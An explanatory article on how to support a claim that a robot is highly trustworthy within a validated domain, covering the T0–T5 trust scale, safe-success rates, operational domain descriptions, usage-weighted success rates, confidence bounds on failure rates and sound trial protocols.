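# Evidence for claiming that a robot is highly trustworthy within a validated domain

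## What a claim of high trustworthiness says

A robot is highly trustworthy within a validated domain when evidence shows that it does several kinds of work there safely and reliably, and that it handles foreseeable faults without a person standing ready to step in. The validated domain is the stated set of tasks, objects, surroundings, people and supervision for which the robot was tested and to which the claim applies. The claim also applies only to the tested configuration, meaning the exact hardware, tools, sensors, software and model versions. Methods for supporting the claim come from robot learning, reliability statistics, machinery safety and automated driving.

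The problem has grown as robots have become more versatile. According to Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, the first generation, from the 1950s to the 1970s, repeated fixed motions without sensor feedback. Robots that plan and learn from experience date from the 2010s. Many recent ones run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a robot can attempt tasks it was not individually programmed to do, but nobody can predict its behaviour by reading a program. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes a gap between capability and assurance, in which a robot may respond fluently to a request and move effectively but give people little basis for judging whether to keep relying on it.

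In an invented example, a wheeled robot with one arm picks orders in a warehouse by driving to a shelf, grasping an item and placing it in a box. A video of it packing one order shows only that it can pack an order. Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that such a video may show the single success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot cannot yet handle. A manager who wants to leave the robot alone on the night shift needs to know how often it packs orders without hitting or breaking anything, given this warehouse's goods and aisles, and what it does if the network drops while it is holding a glass jar.

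The manager's willingness to leave is trust, which is a state of mind. Trustworthiness is a property of the robot, and people can trust a robot that lacks it. *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 works on the subject and finds no generally accepted set of measurable characteristics. It proposes two pillars: the system's ability to do dependably what its makers intend, and the extent to which people can assess that ability. A demonstration gives weak evidence about the first pillar and does very little to improve the second.

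### The T0 to T5 scale

In July 2026, Yang, Chen and colleagues proposed a six-level scale for the strength of such claims in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*. They use "embodied intelligence" to mean AI that acts through a physical body, and define its trustworthiness as "sustained safe success", meaning that the robot reliably completes its intended tasks while the risks stay within acceptable bounds.

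- T0, no trustworthy embodied intelligence: prototypes and demonstrations may look promising, but nobody has substantiated a claim for deployment.
- T1, constrained: the robot performs narrow, largely predefined motions inside independent limits on speed, force and workspace, and a person supervises continuously.
- T2, partially trustworthy: the robot carries out selected skills by itself (a skill is a reusable unit of behaviour, such as grasping or placing), under monitoring and with a person able to take over in time.
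- T3, conditionally trustworthy: the robot takes responsibility for a whole task under validated conditions, including checking the result and recovering from specified deviations, and asks for help while there is still time.
- T4, highly trustworthy: the claim covers several tasks or combinations of skills, and the robot handles a defined set of foreseeable failures without immediate human help.
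- T5, sustained: the claim stays justified while tasks, models and equipment change, because a governed process keeps checking whether the old evidence still applies.

A T4 claim needs evidence from several tasks or skill combinations, all inside a validated domain whose description names such things as permitted tools, payloads and object classes. The robot must also handle the listed failures by itself. If it loses its planner, its learned model, its network connection or a noncritical sensor, local protection such as force limits and collision reflexes must keep working. The robot must then replan, continue with reduced functions, set down its load, retreat or stop, depending on the physical situation. If the invented order picker lost its connection in mid-lift, it might lower the jar to the nearest shelf and park clear of the aisle. A technician may still come an hour later, because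 T4 only rules out depending on someone to react immediately.

Some risk of harm, called residual risk, remains after all protective measures. A T4 claim presupposes that someone has accepted this risk as low enough by stated criteria. Yang, Chen and colleagues write that outside the domain the level "implies neither competence nor safety".

T4 differs from T3 in the fallback, which is what the robot does when it can no longer carry on normally. Their example of T3 is also a warehouse robot, doing specified pick-and-place work within validated workspaces, payloads and object classes. Two copies of the invented order picker could therefore have the same gripper and success rate but belong on different levels. If safety after a wheel jams depends on a worker arriving within a minute, the claim can be no higher than T3.

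A T4 claim holds for a relatively stable configuration, and a new gripper or a retrained model puts it in doubt until someone has worked out which tests to repeat. T5 requires an organisation to have shown that it can manage such changes continually, and can restrict or withdraw the robot's permissions when the evidence no longer applies. Even T5 does not mean that the robot is safe everywhere. Yang, Chen and colleagues also allow for a robot's level to be lowered when evidence expires, monitoring fails or an incident stays unresolved.

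### Five dimensions and the weakest of them

An assessor assigns a level by looking at five dimensions. Capability adequacy covers success, quality, efficiency and robustness over the intended tasks. Safety and residual risk covers the frequency and severity of violations and their foreseeable consequences. System assurance covers the whole machine, from sensors and computing to hardware protection and fallback. Evidence sufficiency is whether the tests and analyses support this claim about this robot. Deployment governance covers the arrangements that keep the claim valid in use, such as monitoring, incident response and control of updates.

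Yang, Chen and colleagues limit the level to what the least adequately supported safety-critical dimension allows, so strength in other dimensions cannot raise it. Suppose the invented order picker has excellent trial results, but its emergency braking runs through a remote server. The weak system assurance caps the level, and another thousand perfect picks would not raise it. Similarly, strict protective measures cannot make up for missing service if they mean the robot hardly ever finishes an order. Yang, Chen and colleagues call all five dimensions jointly necessary but do not specify which are safety-critical or how to compare weak governance with weak evidence, so two careful assessors could disagree about the same robot.

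They would also disagree about numerical thresholds, because the scale sets none. It is a proposal for analysis, and its designers say it does not certify anything. The designers leave quantitative thresholds, acceptable risk and the required evidence to future standards for particular fields. In a comparison of surveys of the area, Yang, Liu and colleagues rate the proposal as covering governance but giving only partial guidance on putting it into practice. "T4" on a data sheet would therefore mean little today unless the domain, the criteria and the test results were listed with it.

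The levels of driving automation in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) also run from 0 to 5, but they classify who does the driving, so T4 is not the robot version of Level 4. An SAE level depends on a feature's design, not its measured performance. A Level 4 feature on a test car remains Level 4 even though a test driver supervises it and steps in when needed. SAE International adds that the numbers don't rank merit, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. A car can therefore have a Level 4 feature before anyone has gathered evidence that it drives well, while a robot without such evidence would be at T0. The two scales do have a parallel in one place. At Level 3 a human must be ready to take over when the system cannot continue, while at Level 4 the system itself brings the car to a minimal risk condition, for example by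 pulling onto the shoulder.

### Safe success

Task success alone cannot carry a claim of this kind, because a robot can reach its goal by dangerous means. Yang, Chen and colleagues sort trials into four outcomes, which the invented order picker can illustrate. In a safe success, it puts the right jar in the box and disturbs nothing. In an unsafe success the jar also arrives, but the arm has swept a bottle off the shelf on the way, or the robot has taken the jar from a cabinet it had no permission to open. In a safe failure it cannot get a grip, leaves the jar where it was and reports the problem. In an unsafe failure it drops the jar in the aisle. Each trial has exactly one of these outcomes, which is why Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, use the same four as a complete division of their test episodes. The main measure follows directly:

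safe-success rate = trials completed without an unacceptable violation ÷ all trials

How far this can fall below plain task success depends on the tasks. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 97 simulated tasks in which the direct route to the goal is hazardous but a safe route exists. In one, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle is resting on the can. If the robot simply moves the can, the bottle falls, but an ordinary checker still records a success. Across four control models, the robot completed 33.7% of trials but only 9.8% safely, so about 71% of the successes were unsafe. Adding a general request to be careful raised safe success to just 10.1%. Because the designers planted a hazard in every scene, these figures do not estimate how often robots act unsafely in ordinary work, but they do show how much an ordinary success check can miss.

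The gap also appears in ordinary benchmark tasks. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used existing simulated tasks unchanged and recorded whether each trial broke limits such as a contact force of 200 newtons, a 5 mm shift of an uninvolved object or a 15-degree tilt of a carried one. The table gives the results for two pairs with nearly equal task success. The figures for safe successes and both kinds of failure were calculated from the published rates by subtraction.

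| Control model (same simulated arm within each pair) | Task success | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.7 | 94.2% | 70.2% | 24.0% | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| UniVLA | 94.8% | 77.7% | 17.1% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| π0.5, before safety training | 99.5% | 85.0% | 14.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| π0.5, after safety training (best of three runs) | 100.0% | 94.5% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

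The first two robots have nearly the same task success rate, but one of them works safely in about 7 more trials out of every 100. The second pair is more striking, because the original model had almost no room left to improve on task success. Fan and colleagues trained it on 607 pairs of trials. Both trials in a pair began from the same position and reached the goal, but only one did so safely, so a success score would have been the same for both. Safe success averaged 90.5% over three runs, somewhat lower than in the best run.

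These results come from simulations, where contact forces can be inaccurate, but in a small pilot on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful trials were also unsafe. Mobile robots show the same pattern. Pham and Luong (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tested six navigation systems in a simulator that lets a robot slide along whatever it bumps into, and found contact in 38.5 to 56.8% of the successful episodes. When they made obstacles block the robot instead, success fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, which shows that some of the original success had depended on the collisions.

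A claim of high trustworthiness depends on what counts as an unacceptable violation. When Fan and colleagues moved their limits moderately up or down, the ranking of the models changed little, but the absolute rates depend on the limits chosen. On one task, taking an object from a drawer and putting it on a counter, every successful trial by every model broke at least one limit. The models may all perform this task unsafely, or the task as posed may require contact that the limit forbids. Somebody has to settle such questions before the trials begin, because otherwise the tester can choose limits that produce the desired result.

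Counting violations without successes would also mislead, because a robot that never moves commits no violations. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses safe success as its main measure and separately reports "vacuous-safe" trials, in which the arm never touched a relevant object. Safe failures need a closer look for the same reason, and Yang, Chen and colleagues propose splitting them into justified interventions and unnecessary interruptions.

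Even a well-defined safe-success rate doesn't measure how severe the failures are. Under a 200-newton limit, contacts of 201 and 500 newtons each count as one failed trial. Yang, Chen and colleagues therefore want the rate published with the severity of violations, the worst outcomes observed, results for separate conditions and the amount of human intervention. A robot that safely completes 99% of its trials may be a fine order picker if the other 1% end in dented boxes, but it is unfit for use if they end in blows to a worker's head.

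### Four kinds of evidence and the case that joins them

A safe-success rate is one of several pieces of evidence, and Yang, Chen and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence by what can go wrong with each. Formal evidence is mathematical proof that a property holds in a model of the robot, such as that its control software can never stop responding. The proof applies to the real robot only as far as the model is accurate. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) includes four case studies, among them a mail robot and a maintenance robot, and the largest software model has 25 states and 35 transitions. Checking a model of that size is feasible and useful, but a model of the control logic can't be used to determine whether a damp cardboard box will slip out of the gripper.

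Statistical evidence supports statements about probability, such as an upper limit on the failure rate at a given confidence level. Its validity depends on how the testers chose their trials. If they tried only the easy shelves, a correct calculation can still lead to a wrong conclusion about the whole warehouse. Empirical evidence is behaviour observed in controlled tests, including simulations, physical trials and tests with deliberately injected faults, and it covers only the situations the testers included. In practice the two overlap, since the same 300 picks provide both the observations and the data for the calculation.

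Operational evidence, which comes from records of actual use, is the most realistic kind of evidence but also the easiest to read too much into. A year without a recorded injury in a warehouse may mean that the robot is safe, but it may also mean that the robot worked few hours, cautious staff kept out of its way, nobody reported the near misses, or people were lucky.

Engineers usually bring such material together in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence and assumptions. If the claim is about safety, they call it a safety case. The main claim is bounded: it specifies the configuration, the tasks, the domain, the authority given to the robot and the criteria for acceptable risk. Narrower claims, which together should establish the main one, cover matters such as the learned model's behaviour, physical limits, containment of faults, recovery and monitoring.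 Each rests on particular tests, proofs or records, with its assumptions written beside it. For the invented order picker, the claim that a network failure causes no harm might rest on a proof about the stopping logic and on 50 trials in which testers disconnected the network. A reader who doubts the main claim can then look for the weak step in the argument.

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) notes, drawing on earlier work on safety cases, that diverse evidence need not be independent. Suppose the simulation, the physical trials and the failure statistics for the invented robot all rely on the same list of goods, and the list omits glass. All three then have the same gap, and adding up their results would only hide it. Yang, Chen and colleagues therefore reject a single combined score and ask for an argument that shows which assumptions the pieces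 of evidence share and which changes or observations would require restricting the robot or testing it again. In the invented warehouse, the arrival of the first pallet of glass jars would be one such change.

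## Describing the domain in which the robot is validated

Evidence about a robot can only be as good as the description of where the robot will work. Automated driving has the most developed method for writing such descriptions. SAE International uses the term operational design domain (ODD) for the conditions a driving system is designed to work in, such as places, weather, times of day and types of road. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that works only inside a bounded area, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), a standard for writing ODDs, sorts the conditions into scenery (fixed features such as lanes and junctions), environmental conditions (weather, light, connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself).

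ISO distinguishes a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to operate in, from its target operational domain, the real conditions where it will drive. The real conditions often include things the ODD leaves out. A validated domain differs from both because it depends on testing, whereas engineers can write an ODD before running any trials. If engineers design an order-picking robot to lift 5 kg but test it only up to 2 kg, they can claim it is trustworthy only up to 2 kg.

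### What a robot's description must add

The order picker has to touch things to do its job, whereas a car should touch only the road. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park et al., 2026) compares kinds of robot work and finds that close physical contact is typically absent from navigation but central to manipulation. Manipulation also depends more on what an instruction means. A harvester, similarly, drives in order to thresh, so *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius et al., 2025) adds a seventh layer, for the work process, to a six-layer model of driving scenes.

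For robots in general, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that the boundary specify the workspace, contact modes (the permitted ways of touching things, such as gripping or pushing), distance from people, communication conditions, task types and supervision, in addition to the configuration, tools, payloads and object classes. Specifying a task type includes defining what the task means. For example, "Put the jar in the box" may or may not require the jar to stand upright, and a tester has to know which before judging a trial.

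Compared with that list, a label such as "indoor use" leaves out nearly everything that affects the robot's ability and the risk. Testers can't tell from it whether a cold store with frost on the jars is inside the domain, which trials would represent the domain fairly, or when they have run enough of them. After a failure, the manufacturer could always call the situation unusual.

To write a testable description of the domain, the team lists the factors (the conditions that vary), sets a range for each, writes a rule for deciding whether any given situation is inside the domain, and states how often each situation occurs in use.

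### Finding the factors

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, find factors by taking a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and changing one thing at a time. They classify each change by what it affects:

- A visual change alters the first camera image, for example a different sink colour.
- A semantic change alters the instruction, for example "put the orange object on the plate".
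- A behavioural change alters the movements that an expert would make, for example a heavier carrot that looks the same.

A single change can affect the image, the instruction, the required movements or any combination of the three. A higher table changes the image and the movements, and replacing the carrot with a courgette changes all three. Within the seven possible combinations, Gao and colleagues describe 22 groups of factors, called axes. For the invented order picker, the procedure would soon produce dimmer lamps, reworded orders, half-empty bottles and higher shelves. The half-empty bottles deserve particular attention because weight, friction and fragility can change the required movement without showing in the image.

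The seven combinations are exhaustive for a robot controlled through images, instructions and actions, but the list of axes is incomplete. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the axes subjectively and may have missed some. The axes also concern a robot's ability to generalise, so none of them covers how close a person is standing to the robot. A team has to add such factors by considering who could get hurt.

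### Which factors move performance most

Gao and colleagues tested three control models on a real arm, using four base tasks and 55 variations of them, with five trials per model and condition (885 trials in all). Purely visual changes generally reduced performance less than changes that required new movements, but moving the camera reduced it severely. Models that performed well under one kind of visual change tended to perform well under the others (an average correlation of 0.84), but across different categories of change the correlation was only 0.02. Good results under changed lighting are therefore weak evidence that a model will handle unfamiliar object shapes, although correlations from so few models are imprecise.

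Simulation allows many more trials. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven factors in a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and *JevVLA* (2026) gives the success rates of a baseline control model on the resulting 10,030 variants.

| Factor | What changes | Variants | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's starting pose | The arm's initial position | 1,550 | 65.0% |
| Camera | Position, angle or field of view | 1,599 | 72.7% |
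| Language | The wording of the instruction | 1,537 | 79.7% |
| Sensor noise | Blur and other image distortions | 1,601 | 81.6% |
| Object layout | Extra objects or a displaced target | 1,525 | 82.0% |
| Lighting | Brightness, direction, colour or shadows | 1,142 | 85.6% |
| Background | Textures of the table and scene | 1,076 | 88.9% |

Other models have different weak points. For the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), changing the camera pose lowered the success rate by 78.8 percentage points, to 9.8%, while changing the object layout lowered it by 21.3 points. Changes in lighting, background and sensor noise each lowered it by less than two points. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) introduced changes in the middle of a task, and moving the target object caused the largest drop for 11 of 14 models. Of the other three, one dropped most when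 the camera moved and two dropped most with sensor noise.

Success also depends on the task. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that, in real-robot trials with unfamiliar camera positions, the same training method led to 30 successes out of 30 with a laptop lid but only 14 out of 30 with a headphone stand, where the headphones needed finer alignment.

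A team therefore cannot copy a ranking of factors from a benchmark and has to measure how each factor affects its own robot on its own tasks. Camera position and starting pose are still sensible factors to test first. They matter especially for the invented order picker, because both change when it parks slightly differently at the shelf for each order.

### Ranges and a rule for what is inside

Each factor needs a range that two people would measure in the same way. For example, "at least 50 lux at the shelf" can be checked with a meter, but people could disagree about whether a shelf is "well lit". The rule then combines the ranges. ASAM (2025), an automotive standards association, publishes OpenODD, a machine-readable format for such rules. Engineers use it to write rules that include or exclude conditions, and software can then check a test scenario against them.

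The rule must also determine whether conditions it does not mention are inside the domain. Felske and colleagues explain that OpenODD offers a restrictive mode, which excludes anything unspecified, and a permissive mode, which includes it. Under a permissive rule, a new, untested product would be inside the domain as soon as it arrived. A claim based on test evidence therefore requires the restrictive mode, at least for anything that could affect safety.

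The invented order picker has one arm with a two-finger gripper and carries items of up to 2 kg over a dry, level floor. It may grip the ordered item and set it down, but it may not push neighbouring items aside or take anything from a person's hand. Nobody watches it, and a technician can arrive within an hour. For every order it runs six skills in sequence: drive to the shelf, find the item, grasp it, carry it, place it in the container and verify the result. It fills 20 orders an hour. Five factors vary within this domain, and each has four values. All the figures, including the share of orders in brackets, are invented.

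| Factor | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object class | Carton (50%) | Tin (25%) | Plastic bottle (20%) | Glass jar (5%) |
| Container | Small box (40%) | Large box (30%) | Plastic tote (20%) | Padded bag (10%) |
| Shelf height | Under 0.5 m (20%) | 0.5–1.0 m (35%) | 1.0–1.5 m (35%) | 1.5–1.8 m (10%) |
| Lighting at the shelf | 50–100 lux (5%) | 100–200 lux (25%) | 200–500 lux (60%) | 500–1,000 lux (10%) |
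| Nearest person | 1–2 m (2%) | 2–4 m (8%) | 4–8 m (20%) | Over 8 m (70%) |

Five factors with four values each give 1,024 combinations. An order is inside the domain if the fixed conditions hold and every factor has one of its listed values. An order with a person 80 cm away is outside the domain, even if the robot might handle it well.

### How often each situation occurs

The shares in the table form a usage distribution, which gives the robot's exposure to each condition, meaning how often the robot meets it in real use. Without one, a success rate applies only to the tester's mix of trials. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures will measure about 94% accuracy, and one who reverses the numbers will measure about 86%. Both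 results are correct for their test sets, but Germany has roughly three dogs for every four cats, so a user there would see 90.7%.

The correction is a weighted average:

success rate in use = sum over all situations of (share of use × success rate in that situation)

Suppose the invented robot safely completes 99% of orders for cartons, tins and plastic bottles but only 80% of orders for glass jars. The same robot would then safely complete 94.3% of orders in a test with equal numbers of each class, 98.1% in the invented warehouse, where jars make up 5% of orders, and 91.4% in a delicatessen's warehouse, where jars make up 40%.

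A benchmark's overall score also depends on its mix of test conditions. The baseline model in the *LIBERO-Plus* table has an overall success rate of 78.6%, but that average reflects how many variants of each kind the benchmark includes. Each variant runs once (*DIVA*, 2026), so sensor noise counts about one and a half times as much as background. If the results were reweighted for a site where only lighting and background changed, equally often, the same model would score about 87%, compared with about 69% for a site where only the camera and starting pose changed.

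Single factors are fairly easy to count, since order records give the share of jars and a few weeks of measurements give the light levels. Combinations are harder to count. If the factors were independent, multiplying their shares would give the frequency of each combination. In the invented warehouse, the most common combinations would then each make up about 3% of orders and occur roughly every 100 minutes. One example is a carton going from a shelf at 0.5–1.0 m into a small box in 200–500 lux with nobody within 8 m. A jar going from the top shelf into a padded bag in the dimmest light, with a person 1–2 m away, would come up once in two million orders, or once in 100,000 hours of work.

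Factors are rarely independent in practice. If the warehouse dims its lights when the staff go home, dim light and nearby people will coincide less often than the product of their frequencies, but if people come over to replace failed lamps, they will coincide more often. In Wiesbrock's method, engineers state the share of each value and describe the known dependencies, and an algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations. He reports that in earlier experiments even rough models of use gave better estimates than combinatorial test selection, which ignores frequency. Combinatorial sets such as covering arrays are meant instead to find faulty combinations with few tests.

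The usage distribution also helps a team decide how finely to divide a factor. Wiesbrock recommends dividing classes of situations until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each one. If the invented robot drops full jars more often than half-empty ones, "glass jar" should become two values. He concedes that a team can hardly ever do this systematically, and recommends making the model as fine as practical.

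Even a correctly weighted average does not replace the results for separate conditions. With an average success rate of 98.1%, the hypothetical robot would still fail to complete a jar order safely about once every five hours.

### Narrow and broad domains

A team that cannot support its claim can either improve the robot or shrink the domain. Guidance from the University of York on autonomous vehicles recommends restricting the operating conditions further if developers cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within those they have defined. Shrinking the domain is often quick and cheap, but it can remove most of the robot's usefulness.

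If the hypothetical team kept only the two most common values of each factor, 32 of the 1,024 combinations would remain. The team would have far fewer situations to set up and understand, but if the factors are independent, those combinations would cover only about 28% of orders. People would have to fill the rest, or the robot would keep arriving at shelves where it was not allowed to work. The robot also needs a fallback each time it leaves the domain, so a narrow domain makes it more important to detect the boundary, which is a separate problem.

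Conditional rules exclude less of the robot's work. Excluding all glass jars would rule out one order an hour in the invented warehouse. Excluding them only when somebody is within 2 m would rule out about one order in a thousand, again assuming independence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes similar decisions during operation: a skill validated in an empty workspace might have to run more slowly near a person, or need extra approval if it involves a hazardous tool. Such a rule depends on accurate measurement, so the team would have to test the person detector too.

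### Factors nobody listed

The standards bodies differ on how complete a description of the operational design domain (ODD) can be. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, in its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, treats a "correct and complete" definition of the ODD as a prerequisite for adequate data. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything that occurs at the place of use. A concept paper from ASAM offers a way to reconcile these positions: an ODD can be complete relative to a reference list if it classifies every listed condition as inside or outside the domain, but the list itself can never be exhaustive.

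Even a good list of factors can omit a lot. None of the seven factors in *LIBERO-Plus* changes an object's weight or friction, or puts a person near the robot. A newer benchmark, *RoboPRO* (2026), lets testers freely combine visual, language and object changes, but they can combine only factors that somebody has already listed.

A restrictive rule gives limited protection because it covers only the listed factors. It excludes a new class of goods, since object class is on the list. But if cold jars arrive covered in condensation, all five factors in the invented example still have permitted values, so the order counts as inside the domain. Test results may reveal an unlisted factor. If jar orders with identical listed values fail much more often on humid mornings, such a factor is probably contributing, and the team can add it and test again. This works only for factors that cause enough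 failures to form a pattern. The trials would show no such pattern for a condition that occurs once a year and causes one serious accident.

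## How many trials it takes to support a claim about one task

Once a team has a written description of the domain, it can run the robot on a task and count safe successes. Suppose the order picker attempts 20 orders and all 20 are safe successes. Its observed failure rate is zero, but a robot that fails one order in ten would still complete 20 orders without a failure about 12% of the time. The team therefore needs to know how high the true failure rate could be, given these results.

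### An upper bound on the failure rate

The calculation treats each trial as an independent draw with the same unknown probability of failure, p. Failure here means any outcome other than a safe success. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

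A robot with a failure rate above the bound would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Physical AI* that the bound is 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 such trials, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. At 20 orders an hour, the hypothetical robot would need to work without a failure for about 15 hours to reach the 1% bound and 150 hours to reach the 0.1% bound.

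If the robot fails k times, the same reasoning leads to the Clopper-Pearson bound, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. It is the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 5%:

sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick which i of the n trials fail. Statisticians call the bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation. A single failure in 50 trials raises the bound from 5.8% to 9.1%. The table, calculated from this formula, shows how many trials a team needs for a given bound.

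| Upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The 95% means that if many teams tested their robots this way, at most 5% of them would get a bound below their robot's true failure rate. It does not mean that this particular robot has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below its bound. A report should state whether the interval is one-sided, as here, or two-sided. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the lower limit on the success rate is 83.2% with a two-sided 95% interval and 86.1% with a one-sided one.

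Like a success rate, the bound holds only for the mix of conditions the testers used. If the team samples 300 orders from the invented warehouse's usage distribution, about 15 will be for glass jars. If all 300 succeed, the bound is 1% for orders in general but 18.1% for jar orders. To support a 1% bound for jar orders, the team would have to run 299 of them without a failure.

### The cost of comparisons

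Teams also need to compare failure rates, for instance to find out whether a retrained model works better than the old one. This takes more trials, because both measured rates are uncertain. A standard formula for the number of trials per version is:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (a − b)²

Here a and b are the two true success rates and m is their average. The constant 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To tell a success rate of 60% from one of 70%, a team needs about 356 trials per version, or 712 in all, a figure that Gao, Gautam and colleagues also give. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials. When success rates are close to 100%, the gaps between them can only be small, so telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% one takes about 2,300 trials per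 version.

Pairing trials, by running both versions from the same starting conditions, can reduce the number of trials needed. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, calculates the numbers for success rates of 50% and 70%. Without pairing, the test needs 93 trials per version. With pairing, the number depends on how often one version succeeds where the other fails. The test needs 57 pairs if that happens in 30% of pairs, but 96 if it happens in 50%, which is no improvement over unpaired trials.

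### Stopping early

A tester who watches the results come in will be tempted to stop when they look good and continue when they don't. A robot that fails exactly 1% of its orders has a 5% chance of completing 299 orders without a failure and so passing a test for a 1% bound. Suppose the team sees one failure in those 299 orders, then decides to continue to 473 and accept the robot if it does not fail again. Both test lengths come from the table, but the option to continue raises the robot's chance of passing to about 7.6%. A team that keeps extending the test will eventually pass such robots far more often than the stated 5%.

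Sequential tests allow for repeated looks at the data. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe one for deciding whether a new control policy (the program or model that chooses the robot's movements) is better than an old one. It works like a series of bets:

1. The tester starts with a score of 1 and chooses a stake between 0 and 1, using only earlier results.
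2. Both policies run one trial, and each gets a mark from 0 to 1.
3. The tester multiplies the score by 1 + stake × (new policy's mark − old policy's mark).
4. If the score reaches 20, the tester stops and declares the new policy better. Otherwise the next pair of trials begins, up to a limit set in advance.

If the new policy is no better, the score does not grow on average, whatever stakes are used. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so the tester can check the score after every trial. With a constant stake of 0.5 and marks of only 0 or 1, reaching 20 would take eight trials in which the new policy succeeded and the old one failed, with no trials where the reverse happened.

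Snyder and colleagues applied several sequential tests to recorded trials from a Toyota Research Institute study. When they scored each trial only as a success or failure, the tests needed 16 to 25% fewer trials than the fixed plan of 500 on real robots, and 25 to 35% fewer than the fixed plan of 2,000 in simulation. When they gave partial credit for completed steps, the savings rose to about 45% on real robots and about 70% in simulation. With partial credit, their own method also separated the policies on four of the five real tasks, while the best test using only success or failure separated them on two.

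These savings help a team choosing between policies, but they carry over only partly to a claim of trustworthiness. A robot that drops a jar after carrying it nine-tenths of the way has made good progress but still failed. No sequential test can establish a 1% bound in fewer than 299 trials. If a test could accept a robot after 200 successes in a row, a robot with a 1% failure rate would pass at least 13% of the time. Early stopping can still save the team from finishing a test that the robot is clearly going to fail. The team must then report an interval designed for early stopping because, as Abuelsamen points out, ordinary intervals assume that the number of trials was fixed in advance.

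### A sound protocol

The formulas assume that the list of successes and failures is fair, so the team has to make sure it is. It should set the success criterion, including the time limit, before the first trial, as it does with the safety limits. Abuelsamen cites a method whose success rate changes by nearly 20 percentage points when its developers apply two different sets of thresholds to the same trials.

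*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), a Toyota study, used a careful protocol to compare policies on two-armed robots, with tasks ranging from turning a mug upright to coring and slicing an apple. The researchers ran 50 real trials, or rollouts, for each combination of task, policy and condition, and usually 200 in simulation. Each policy had one turn from each starting arrangement of objects, in random order, and the person running the trial did not know which policy was in control. Between turns, that person restored the arrangement by moving the objects until the live camera picture matched a stored image laid over it.

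Random order matters because conditions drift during a day of testing. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) uses the same design and lists lighting, wear and the operator's attention among the things that drift. If one policy ran all its trials in the morning and another in the afternoon, the drift would look like a difference between the policies. A team testing a single robot has no rival policy to conceal, but it can shuffle the order of the test conditions and have someone other than the developers judge the outcomes. It should also record how each trial began, so that others can recreate the failures and check that the trials represent the domain.

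In the Toyota study, evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each trial, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials and disagreed about success in 2.31% of them. Errors of that size hardly affect a comparison between policies that succeed about half the time. But they would undermine a claim that a robot fails in less than 1% of trials, because the scoring errors could outnumber the failures. A team making such a claim needs to score trials more accurately, for example by having two people judge every recording.

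The study also shows why the success criterion should include a time limit. The mug task had a higher success rate on real robots than in simulation, but a timer ended each simulated trial, while the operator decided when to stop the real ones. When the Toyota team applied the simulator's time limit to the real trials, the success rate on real robots fell to a similarly low level.

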